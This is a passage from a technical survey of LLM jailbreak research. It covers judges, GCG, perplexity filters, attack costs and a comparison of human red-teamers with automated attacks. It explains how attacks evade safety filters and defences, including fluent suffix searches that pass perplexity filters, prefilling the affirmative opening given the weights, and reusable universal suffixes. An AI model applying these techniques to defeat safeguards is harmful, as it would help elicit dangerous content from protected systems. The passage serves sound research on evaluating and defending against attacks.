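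### How the judge changes the result

While building the benchmark, Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the replies alone could change success rates by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases. Papers had used different lengths. In a longer reply, the model has more room to write one of the listed phrases, even in the middle of a harmful answer, or to refuse after an affirmative opening. The limit of 512 tokens was long enough for the new judge's results to stabilise.

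HarmBench also compared automated judges' verdicts with people's. Phrase matching agreed with people in 70% of cases, a GPT-4 judge in 88% and HarmBench's new judge in 93%. Phrase matching correctly classified only 28% of harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request.

Tan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge changes GCG's success rate. When GPT-4o read the replies for harmful content, the rates on their two small models were 62.6% and 39.9%. Phrase matching gave 93.3% and 68.7%. They also tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse string to escape dead ends. On Llama 3.2 1B, the larger of the two models, it raised the phrase-matching rate from 68.7% to 73.6% but made no clear difference to the GPT-4o rate, so a researcher using only phrase matching, the weaker judge, could have reported an improvement.

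A better judge can still make large errors. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 replies, about half of them real successes, and compared several judges' verdicts with the majority label. The last two columns show the result of applying the formula from the opening section, tα + f(1 − α), to the judges' error rates.

| Judge | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed | Measured rate if the true rate is 50% | Measured rate if the true rate is 5% |
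|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 23% | 16% | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 7% | 55% | 20% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 47% | 30% | 9% |

Phrase matching looks accurate when half the attacks work, because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. On a robust model, it can give a success rate five times the true one. The percentages are rough, since each comes from about 50 replies, and a judge's errors will vary with the model and the attack.

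Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open model trained to classify unsafe text, because it rarely classified a failure as a success, although it missed nearly half of the real successes. They used it both to stop PAIR's search and to calculate the published rate. Because the search stops at the first accepted reply, the judge has up to 90 chances to make a mistake on each request. If Llama Guard accepted failures at random 7% of the time, nearly every request would appear to succeed. PAIR scored 0% on Claude 2, presumably because plain refusals are easy to classify, but evasive or half-finished answers could still inflate the rate on other models. HarmBench forbids attackers to optimise against the final judge and supplies a separately trained one for use during the search.

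### Why reports of GCG's success disagree

Different groups have reported very different success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B, even though the model is fixed and its weights are public. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, collected five published figures for AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. The highest, from Zou and colleagues, appears to be the success rate of their universal suffix on the same 25 requests they used to find it, since 22 out of 25 is exactly 88%.

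The table shows how much the results vary even among tests whose conditions are known.

| Test on Llama 2 7B | GCG's success rate |
|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, one suffix for many requests, on new requests | 84% |
| Zou and colleagues, a suffix for each request | 56% |
| Mazeika and colleagues, a suffix for each request | 32.5% |
| Mazeika and colleagues, one suffix for many requests | 21.2% |
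| Chao and colleagues, a suffix for each request | 2% |

The universal suffix did better than separate suffixes in the original 2023 study of GCG, but worse in HarmBench in 2024. Readers of the two studies could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about whether searching over many requests makes GCG stronger.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis blame the spread mainly on GCG's randomness. This is plausible for universal suffixes, where one lucky search raises the success rate on every request, but much less so when each request has its own search, because the luck averages out. With 100 separate searches, the standard error is at most five percentage points, so chance alone would almost never produce a gap like that between 56% and 2%.

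They suggest two further reasons for GCG's poor results in their own experiments, which used newer models. Their version of the program stops early when it finds no better candidates, and developers have probably trained newer models against well-known attacks. Early stopping and other code changes could also explain part of the spread on Llama 2, but newer training can't, because that model's weights have not changed.

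Search length doesn't explain the 2% either, because Chao and colleagues ran the original code for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, as Zou and colleagues did. Chao and colleagues' judge was stricter, but a judge that misses 47% of successes would reduce Llama 2's original 56% only to about 30%. On Vicuna, the judge could explain nearly all of the drop, since the same error would reduce the original 99% to about 53%, and they measured 56% on a larger version of that model. For Llama 2, the more likely causes are the different requests and the default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), though the comparison doesn't separate the two. Chao and colleagues also cut replies off at 150 tokens.

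A GCG success rate from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a new attack or defence in another. Researchers need to rerun GCG with the same requests, instructions and judge, and check that it does about as well as others have found under similar conditions. Otherwise a new attack or defence can look better than it is because GCG was run badly.

### Whether larger models are harder to attack

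Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and vulnerability within six families of models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* had suggested that larger models can be harder to attack. GCG succeeded for 32.5% of requests on Llama 2 7B, 30.0% on 13B and 37.5% on 70B. In each of the other five families, they ran GCG on two sizes, and the larger model was slightly more vulnerable. Differences between families were far greater, so they concluded that training matters much more than size. The exception was copyrighted text, where they suspect that small models fail because they cannot reproduce it.

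Two later studies found that larger models resist GCG better. Tan and colleagues compared three models that differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size. Ehghaghi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within the Qwen2.5 family, whose developer used the same training methods for each size. The table shows success within ten steps. JailBroken disguises the request in one of eight standard ways.

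| | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| JailBroken | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The computation GCG needed to reach a 50% success rate also grew 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Most of this growth comes from running a model about 15 times as large, so it is not good evidence that the search needs many more steps.

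These results conflict less than they seem to. The largest Qwen2.5 model in the 2026 experiments is only as large as the smallest models in HarmBench, so robustness to GCG might improve up to about 7 billion parameters and then level off. The searches also differed in length. The 2026 experiments used ten steps with 128 candidates each, which measures how quickly an attack succeeds, while HarmBench's 20-minute searches come closer to measuring whether it succeeds at all. A larger model could take longer to break and still fail just as often in a long search.

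Mazeika and colleagues have little evidence on the largest models, because Llama 2 70B was the only model of about that size on which they ran GCG directly. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the effect of size in only one model family. Long searches on a single family from half a billion to 70 billion parameters, with the same judge throughout, would show whether size prevents attacks or only delays them. For PAIR and the stock disguises, the two studies' results agree, and they give a developer little reason to expect protection from size alone.

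## Filtering out gibberish: the perplexity defence and the search for fluent text

R2D2 trains the model to refuse requests that contain GCG strings. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and block the strings before they reach it, because they don't look like anything a person would type. GCG keeps whichever tokens make "Sure, here is" a more likely reply, and *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out that no part of GCG's loss rewards readable text. The result is usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and code.

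### Measuring how unlikely a text is

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. For a text x of n tokens,

perplexity(x) = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)].

Perplexity is the model's average loss per token over the input, converted from a logarithm back into an ordinary number. A perplexity of 45 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among 45 equally likely tokens. The probabilities in this example are invented.

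| Text | Probability of each token | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teapot is blue | 0.05, 0.001, 0.25, 0.02 | 3.8 | 45 |
| glaze seven under moon | 0.0001, 0.00001, 0.0002, 0.00002 | 10.0 | 22,000 |

A filter with a perplexity limit of 1,000 passes the first text and blocks the second. But if the four random words follow 36 tokens of ordinary text with the same average loss as the teapot sentence, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 83 and passes. A windowed filter would still catch the last four words, because it checks each short stretch of the message separately.

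Harmless text can also have high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd", so one stray letter would put the sentence over the limit.

### Catching GCG strings in 2023

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested both kinds of filter on five open models, using each model's own probabilities. The researchers wanted the filter to catch only the suffixes, so they set the limit at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, which let all of those harmful requests through. The windowed version used ten-token stretches.

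Without a filter, the suffixes worked on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% of requests to Guanaco, as measured by the study's phrase-matching judge. The plain filter missed 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the other four, and the windowed filter missed none on any model.

The filters also blocked ordinary prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the plain filter blocked an average of 6% and the windowed filter 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco. The researchers considered these rates too high for a filter that simply discards prompts, and suggested passing suspicious ones to other defences instead.

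Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, reduced the false alarms by considering a prompt's length as well as its perplexity. They used GPT-2 to score 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, or contained code, mathematics or languages other than English. GCG prompts are fairly long because the suffix is added to a complete request, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both measures. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

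### Asking GCG for fluent text

All of these were static tests of a search that had no reason to avoid the filter. The baseline study then gave it one, by changing the loss to

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_perplexity,

where α sets how much the search cares about fluency. With α at 0.1, nearly every string passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more weight on fluency, the attack worked no better than the bare request. The researchers concluded that the filter held up even against an attacker who knew about it, at least "with currently available optimizers".

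Their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they shortened the suffix from 20 tokens to 10, with α still at 0.1, the success rate rose from 32% to 52% and the share of strings that passed the windowed filter rose from 17% to 32%. The study reports these rates separately, but if passing and succeeding were independent, about 5% of the longer suffixes and 17% of the shorter ones would have done both. A threefold gain from changing one setting suggests that the search was far from its limit.

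### Rewriting the input instead

The same study tried two defences that alter every prompt rather than blocking some. In the first, ChatGPT paraphrased the prompt before the target model saw it. The table gives attack success rates.

| | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | No suffix, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

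On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. It could do little for Alpaca, which complied with nearly everything anyway. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco.

An attacker could also try to control the paraphraser. The researchers used GCG to find an input that made Llama 2 7B, acting as the paraphraser, return a chosen ten-token adversarial string word for word. They demonstrated only this half of an attack, on one example, and needed the paraphraser's weights to do it. Still, the result suggests that paraphrasing is a weaker defence than it appears in the table.

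The other defence, retokenisation, keeps the text but splits some of its tokens into smaller ones, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This can disrupt an adversarial suffix, which may depend on an exact sequence of tokens, while models still cope fairly well with ordinary words in pieces. At the best setting, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. But splitting the tokens also raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered without any suffix, from 6% to 11%.

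The researchers then tried suffixes made of single characters separated by spaces, which leave nothing to split. On Vicuna, these worked no better than no suffix. This was a poor test of an adaptive attacker because the researchers searched for the suffixes without the defence in place.

### Fluency as a limit on the search

A perplexity filter turns the attacker's problem into a constrained search:

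minimise L(x) over all strings x, subject to perplexity(x) ≤ T.

A perplexity filter with a limit of T lets through at most Tⁿ strings of n tokens. This is because any string that passes has, by the definition of perplexity, a probability of at least 1/Tⁿ, and the probabilities of all strings of that length add up to 1. For 20 tokens and a limit of 1,000, at most 10⁶⁰ strings can pass, out of about 10⁹⁰ possible strings with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

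At most one random string in 10³⁰ therefore passes the filter. This hinders an algorithm that starts from nonsense and changes one token at a time, since nearly every neighbouring string is nonsense too. If one candidate in a hundred passes, GCG has to propose 51,200 to fill its usual batch of 512. The limit may also raise the lowest achievable loss. But up to 10⁶⁰ strings still pass, and the filter provides no evidence that all of them are harmless.

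The weighted loss in the baseline study was an awkward way to search this smaller space because it keeps rewarding fluency after a string has passed the filter, even when this weakens the attack. A hard limit avoids this by discarding candidates above the threshold and ignoring fluency below it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) handles a windowed likelihood filter this way in its tests of combined defences, applying the filter to each new generation of candidates exactly as it would run in deployment.

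### One limit for five attacks

Chat models make an inconvenient yardstick for comparing attacks, because each one gives the same string a different perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced them with counts of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text. In its simplest form, the probability of token v after token u is

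p(v | u) = (number of times v follows u) / (number of times u occurs).

These probabilities go into the usual perplexity formula. The score does not depend on which model is under attack, and a tester can look up the pair of tokens that caused a rejection.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, under this limit. With the filter on, unmodified GCG had an average success rate of about 1%. (The paper gives the average as 0.09, but that is the sum of the column.) They then adapted the attacks to stay within the limit. The discrete searches' success rates rose again, and they clearly outperformed the attacks that use a language model to write prompts. Even so, success rates on recent safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported.

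The ranking of the attacks thus depends on whether the tester adapts them to the filter. PAIR produces readable prompts, so in a static test the filter hardly affects it but makes GCG look useless.

The adapted strings were not good English. The effective ones exploited rare pairs of tokens, some absent from the collected text and others typical of Reddit or computer code. A filter that checks only neighbouring tokens can pass a string that makes no sense as a whole, so this limit was easier to meet than the baseline study's. But Boreiko and colleagues also adapted an attack to a filter based on the target model's own perplexity. The attack succeeded just as often, and the filter only increased the computation it needed. This is much stronger evidence against the 2023 conclusion, because the filter was of the same general kind as the baseline study's.

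### Fluent attacks in 2026

Another approach is to propose only words that fit the surrounding text. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (GCD; Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. GCD scores each proposal by how likely the target is to respond with the affirmative opening, with a penalty for high perplexity. It needs the target's token probabilities but not its weights.

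The filter in these tests used a strict limit that would reject a tenth of real user prompts. The table gives success rates on 48 harmful requests.

| | GCG, no filter | GCG, filter | AutoDAN, filter | GCD, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.1% | 0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.8% | 0% | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 0% | 0% | 70.8% |

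The filter blocked none of the successful GCD attacks. AutoDAN, from 2023, already got through it on the two easier models, so GCD's advance is on Llama 3. When Turbal and colleagues removed the fluency penalty on Llama 3 8B, average perplexity rose from 78 to 949 and the success rate with the filter on fell to 16.7%.

The comparison with GCG is weaker evidence for GCD than it looks. GCG had no fluency term, so its zero scores only repeat the static result from 2023. Each attack had an hour per request on compressed versions of the models, and GCG reached 25% on the uncompressed Llama 3 8B. GCD also chose its final prompts from a pool after other models had rated the replies. The filter still failed to stop a search designed to get past it.

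### What the filter still catches

A perplexity filter takes little compute and still stops copied suffixes and attackers who run the published GCG code unchanged, but its protection is narrow. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports Google DeepMind's tests on two versions of Gemini 1.5. With the false alarm rate held to about 1%, a filter detected 75% and 69% of injections from a search that adds random-looking tokens, but none from two attacks that produce readable text.

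*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found the same with jailbreaks in ordinary language. Its perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 prompts at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful attacks. The paper calls this a failure of deployment rather than design, which seems right. The detector was not designed to catch fluent text, and a developer who relies on it for that has misunderstood what the 2023 tests measured. Those tests showed that the filter recognised the output of one search, which had been free to write gibberish. They did not establish whether a different search could find readable strings, which later proved possible.

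Better detectors may catch some of the fluent attacks that perplexity filters miss. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, track the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many continuations are about equally likely. Their program measures a baseline entropy over the developer's standing instructions, adds up deviations from it through the user's message, and raises an alarm if entropy stays high for long enough. They tested it on 1,012 prompts from five attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have perplexities similar to those of the more fluent attacks.

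On Llama 2 7B, whole-prompt perplexity ranked an attack above a harmless prompt 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while the entropy score did so 88% of the time. Perplexity did poorly largely because of how the harmless prompts were chosen, but the entropy score was tested on the same prompts. None of the five attacks included a penalty for raising entropy, so the entropy score has not yet been through the kind of test that the perplexity filter failed.

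## Counting the computation: what an attack costs

A perplexity filter that fails to stop an attack can still increase the computation the attack needs. Boreiko and colleagues measured this increase in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* by running a random search for suffixes against Llama 2 7B on 50 requests. They counted FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers. With no filter, the search succeeded for 90% of requests and used a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. When it had to get past a filter based on the model's own perplexity, it succeeded for 62%, and the median rose to 2.3 × 10¹⁷, about seven times as much. Whether that increase protects anyone depends on how much an attacker would pay for 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which a success rate doesn't measure.

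### The cost of one GCG step

A language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes. A forward pass through a model with N parameters on a text of L tokens therefore takes about 2NL FLOPs, and a backward pass takes about twice as many.

Ehghaghi and colleagues used these rules to put three kinds of attack on one scale. Their version of GCG scores 128 candidates at each step and computes one gradient. They charge the gradient as three forward passes, two for the backward pass and one for GCG's extra work on a large vocabulary. The search part of a step then costs

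(128 + 3) × 2NL.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, one search step takes 131 × 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 100, or about 183 trillion FLOPs. Scoring candidates accounts for nearly all of this, so counting the gradient as two or four passes changes the total by only about 1%. The model's reply and the judge's verdict require additional computation. A reply of 250 tokens takes 3.5 trillion FLOPs, so one search step uses about as much computation as 50 replies.

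In a standard run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each, scoring the candidates takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

### Success against computation

A risk-compute curve shows how an attack's success rate grows with the compute used. For each number of steps λ, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within λ steps against the average FLOPs used per request. The attack on each request stops once it succeeds. They summarise the curve by C@0.5, the average FLOPs per request at the smallest tested λ that gives a success rate of at least 50%.

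Suppose a tester runs an attack on four requests, and each step uses 10 units of computation per request. The attack succeeds on two requests at step 1, on one at step 3, and never on the last. After one step, the success rate is 50%, so C@0.5 is 10. After four steps, the rate is 75% and the tester has used 10, 10, 30 and 40 units on the four requests, an average of 22.5.

The table gives C@0.5, in trillions of FLOPs, for six of the study's ten models on HarmBench's requests. "Templates" means JailBroken's stock disguises, with one picked at random for each attempt.

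| | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example replies | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR and 17 times as much as the templates. Tulu 3's last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can check, greatly reduced the computation the templates needed, and their success rate within ten attempts rose from 67% to 90%. The extra safety training of Qwen3-4B lowered PAIR's success rate and increased the computation it needed by about 40%. The same training raised GCG's success rate and brought it within reach of 50%.

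Averaging over all requests also makes it harder to see which ones take little computation to attack. On the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, the templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% on harassment as on cybercrime. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training data covered some kinds of harm much better than others.

### Reading the ten-step results

These searches lasted at most ten steps, so "not reached" means only that GCG did not get to 50% within those steps. The figures do not show how high it could get on any of these models with more steps.

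These figures may not reflect much searching either. At 183 trillion FLOPs a step, 400 trillion FLOPs is little more than two steps. GCG changes one token per step, so on average half the requests to Qwen2.5-7B succeeded while most of the suffix was still exclamation marks. Many might have succeeded without a suffix, but the published results table has no success rate for the bare requests.

The judge may also have overcounted PAIR's successes, because it was given the attacker's latest prompt and the reply but not the original request. In the study's worked example, PAIR began with a request about pirating files without getting caught and ended by asking how to share open-source software. The model gave an ordinary answer and the judge recorded a success. If this happened often, PAIR needs more computation per real success than the table suggests.

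The study's compute figures are also inconsistent. It gives the judge 8 billion parameters and an average input of about 2,000 tokens, so each verdict takes 32 trillion FLOPs, more than the 23 trillion reported for the whole template attack on Qwen2.5-7B. The published totals must therefore include less compute for judging than these figures imply. Counting the full amount would narrow the gap between GCG and the other two attacks, though GCG would still use the most compute.

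### Hours and dollars

In HarmBench's experiments, a GCG search took about 20 minutes per request on an A100, a common data-centre chip. If each search needed the formula's 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the chip would have performed 300 trillion a second, close to its advertised maximum of 312 trillion. Real programs rarely come so close, so the software probably did less work than the formula counts. One way to reduce the work is to store the results for the unchanging start of the prompt and reuse them for every candidate. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a step with this shortcut and 512 candidates takes about 1.3 seconds on the newer H100, or about 11 minutes for 500 steps.

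Dotsinski and Eustratiadis put the computation for separate GCG searches on 100 requests at about 64 A100-hours. That is about 38 A100-minutes per search if the total covers one model, or about 13 if it covers all three models in their study.

The best guide to prices is another red-teaming project, *AgenticRed* (2026). It used 360 GPU-hours, split equally among an H100 and two cheaper chips, and put their cost at $500 to $1,000 at Amazon's 2025 prices, or $1.40 to $2.80 an hour. None of the three chips was an A100 and prices have changed since, so the conversions below are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

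| | A100 time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One GCG search in HarmBench | 20 minutes | $0.50–0.90 |
| Separate GCG searches for 100 requests | 64 hours | $90–180 |
| Universal GCG suffixes for three models | 16 hours | $22–45 |

At HarmBench's speed, the 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs needed to get past the perplexity filter would cost 30 to 60 cents.

Failed attempts also cost money, so *TRACE* (2026) divides the average spending per request by the success rate to get the expected cost of one success. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of HarmBench's requests against Llama 2 7B, so each success cost about $1.40 to $2.80 on average. *TRACE* rates a defence by dividing the cost per success with the defence by the cost without it, so a defence that halves the success rate and doubles the spending per request scores 4.

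Other attacks are far cheaper. *The Trojan Example* (2025) estimates that its template attack costs less than two cents per request, with five attempts against GPT-4o at the developer's list prices. An attacker who has a model's weights can also skip the search and write the affirmative opening straight into the reply. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three versions of such an opening, and at least one worked for 90% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. The whole experiment on three models took about seven A100-hours, including judging. For these models, the compute needed for a GCG search is therefore a poor measure of how well protected they are.

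### Spreading the cost of a suffix

A universal suffix needs one search, however many requests it then serves. If the search costs S, a single query costs q and the attacker has m requests, the cost per request is

S/m + q.

At GCG's original settings, searching for one suffix over 25 requests takes at most 25 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷, or 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If the suffix is then used on 10,000 requests, this is 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per request, one four-hundredth of the compute for a separate search. If it works as often as separate suffixes would, the single search has used less compute than separate searches by the 26th request. Attackers can also share a suffix, so that only the first has to run the search and the others only have to send queries.

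One weakness of FLOP accounting, which Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge, is that it would record zero FLOPs for an attacker who looks up a ready-made jailbreak. They argue that such strings have little value because developers will soon block them. That is plausible for a service that its developer can update, but not for weights that people have already downloaded. The figure of 23 trillion FLOPs for the templates also leaves out the hours people spent writing them.

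### Counting calls to the model

An attacker who uses a commercial service may worry less about computation than about being noticed. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) objects to FLOPs as the only measure because outsiders do not know how many a closed model uses, and because computation on the attacker's own machine does not expose the attacker. But each call to the target risks a rate limit or a suspended account. The paper therefore gives 11 black-box attacks the same number of target calls and counts calls to the attacker's own helper model separately.

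The ranking of attacks changed with the number of calls allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded for 60.5% of requests within five calls, while an attack that only makes random changes to the text succeeded for 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random attack succeeded for 96.0% and TAP for 91.5%. Another attack, ReNeLLM, averaged about four target calls per request across five models, but it first made many calls to a helper model to rewrite and check each prompt. None of the attacks that use a language model to write prompts made both the fewest target calls and the fewest helper calls.

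Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, fold the calls into a single score. An attack that succeeds after K additional calls, out of a maximum of N, earns

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

instead of 1, and a failure earns 0. A success that uses the whole budget therefore still earns 0.8. On three open models, the score was 7 to 8.7 percentage points below GCG's ordinary success rate and 3.4 to 12 points below PAIR's.

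The score is a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses. N is each attack's own limit, 250 steps for GCG and 20 for PAIR, so 20 PAIR calls can incur the same penalty as 250 GCG steps. PAIR's scores are exactly 80% of its success rates on all three models (60% becomes 48%, for example), apparently because every success was penalised as if it had used all 20 calls. The argument for counting calls is that they risk detection, but this hardly applies to GCG, because an attacker who has the weights can run the search unobserved.

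### Repeated random attempts

Random changes, such as swapping letters or capitalising some of them, need neither gradients nor a helper model. Generating 1,000 replies of 250 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1,000 calls and, by the formula above, 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about 1% of a full GCG run.

A developer may want to estimate how well such an attack would work with more attempts than the test allowed. The obvious estimate of the chance that a request succeeds at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is its observed success rate. If a request failed in all 100 test attempts, this estimate is zero for any N, even though more attempts might succeed.

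Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how the chance of success varies between requests. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If F(n) is the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts, the share after N attempts is then approximately

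F(N) = F(n) × (n/N)ᵃ,

where a is smaller when more requests have a chance of success near zero. If 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and a is 0.5, about 6% survive 1,000. Getting the share down to 5% takes 1,600.

They tested the new method with three attacks on two models. Its forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method. Random text changes reached a success rate of 92.6% on GPT-4.1-mini. The obvious method had predicted 77.2% and the new one 89.4%.

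These success rates depend heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly marks one failure in 1,000 as a success, a request that the model always refuses has a 63% chance of being counted as a successful attack after 1,000 attempts. An accurate forecast of the measured rate can therefore overstate the danger.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the formula's fixed exponent. In Biroli's model, each request has its own difficulty, each random change adds an obstacle, and there are fewer nearly impossible requests than a beta distribution implies. The exponent then grows with the number of attempts, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would eventually overestimate the language model's safety. Biroli's model was fitted to at most 100 random changes per request and predicted the results at 10,000 on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of these experiments added noise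 to the embeddings, which requires access to the weights, but a check with changes to characters supported the same structure.

Sampling can also reduce the compute an optimised attack needs. Testers using GCG usually draw one reply per string, although drawing another takes far less compute than another search step. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that stopping the search earlier and drawing 100 to 200 replies can match the harm achieved by the usual method with up to 100 times fewer FLOPs.

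### Whether a higher price is protection

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for making attacks more expensive. Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the effort needed to break them, because attackers will not spend more than a result is worth. On this view, an imperfect model is good enough if it is too expensive to attack.

Boreiko and colleagues disagree, and think the perplexity filter's extra computation gives a false sense of robustness, because the attack succeeded equally often against their own filter, which takes much less computation. The extra computation makes testing harder for researchers with fixed budgets without making the model safer. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a day of computing a barrier, and at the prices above it costs about $35 to $65 per A100.

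The work factor is a sound principle, but the amounts of work here are tiny. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The perplexity filter multiplied the attacker's work by seven, which raised the cost from cents to less than a dollar. That could deter someone who needs a separate search for each of a million requests of little value, but a universal suffix would remove most of the cost. For someone who badly wants one dangerous answer, even a thousandfold increase would bring the price to only a few hundred dollars. Limits on calls may protect closed models better, but Menon and Cheng leave open how well monitoring would catch these attacks.

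The computation measured for an attack is also only an upper limit on what an attacker needs. Cryptographers trust their estimates because decades of work have failed to find much faster attacks on the best ciphers. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to any defence, and concede that doing so would probably make the models look weaker. The winning team in the 2023 trojan contest made GCG about seven times faster, and the perplexity filter had increased the computation by about the same factor.

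## Expert humans against automated attacks: two studies with opposite results

An attacker can also write prompts by hand, which takes almost no computation but a good deal of time. Two studies compared manual and automated attacks and reached opposite conclusions, though "automated" means something different in each. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found that experienced testers at the data company Scale AI got past defences that had stopped nearly every automated attack. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found that people who used automation solved security puzzles more often than people who worked by hand.

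### Half an hour against a defended model

Li and colleagues tested four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, against 240 HarmBench requests, none of them for copyrighted text.

- RR, short for representation rerouting, disrupts the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content, so that it writes gibberish instead.
- LAT, or latent adversarial training, disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway.
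- DERTA trains the model to break off and refuse at any point in an answer, not only at the start.
- CYGNET, a closed model from the security company Gray Swan, uses a mechanism like RR's. In Gray Swan's chat interface, the conversation ends when the mechanism detects harmful content.

Most of the testers had worked on at least three leading models before those models were released. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, saw only the model's text, and knew nothing of what colleagues had tried. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked every full success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester took over the request. GPT-4o then judged only the approved conversations, so it could only lower the number of successes.

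The six automated attacks used HarmBench's default settings, and each was limited to a single turn. GCG and AutoPrompt had the model's weights, while PAIR and three others worked from its outputs. The second row of the table counts a request if any of the six succeeded.

| | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
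| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2% | 0% | 23.8% | no figure |
| Average time of a successful human attempt | 13.9 min | 17.3 min | 12.6 min | 16.5 min |

The testers beat the combined attacks by 43.4 percentage points on RR, 65.4 on LAT and 19.6 on DERTA. The comparison for CYGNET is less exact because the zeros for automated attacks come from the paper that introduced the model, and its researchers may have used different standing instructions. Still, the testers' 70.4% success rate is far above zero, and it counts only successes that came before the mechanism fired. Including later successes, which the developer interface allowed, raises the rate to 77.5%.

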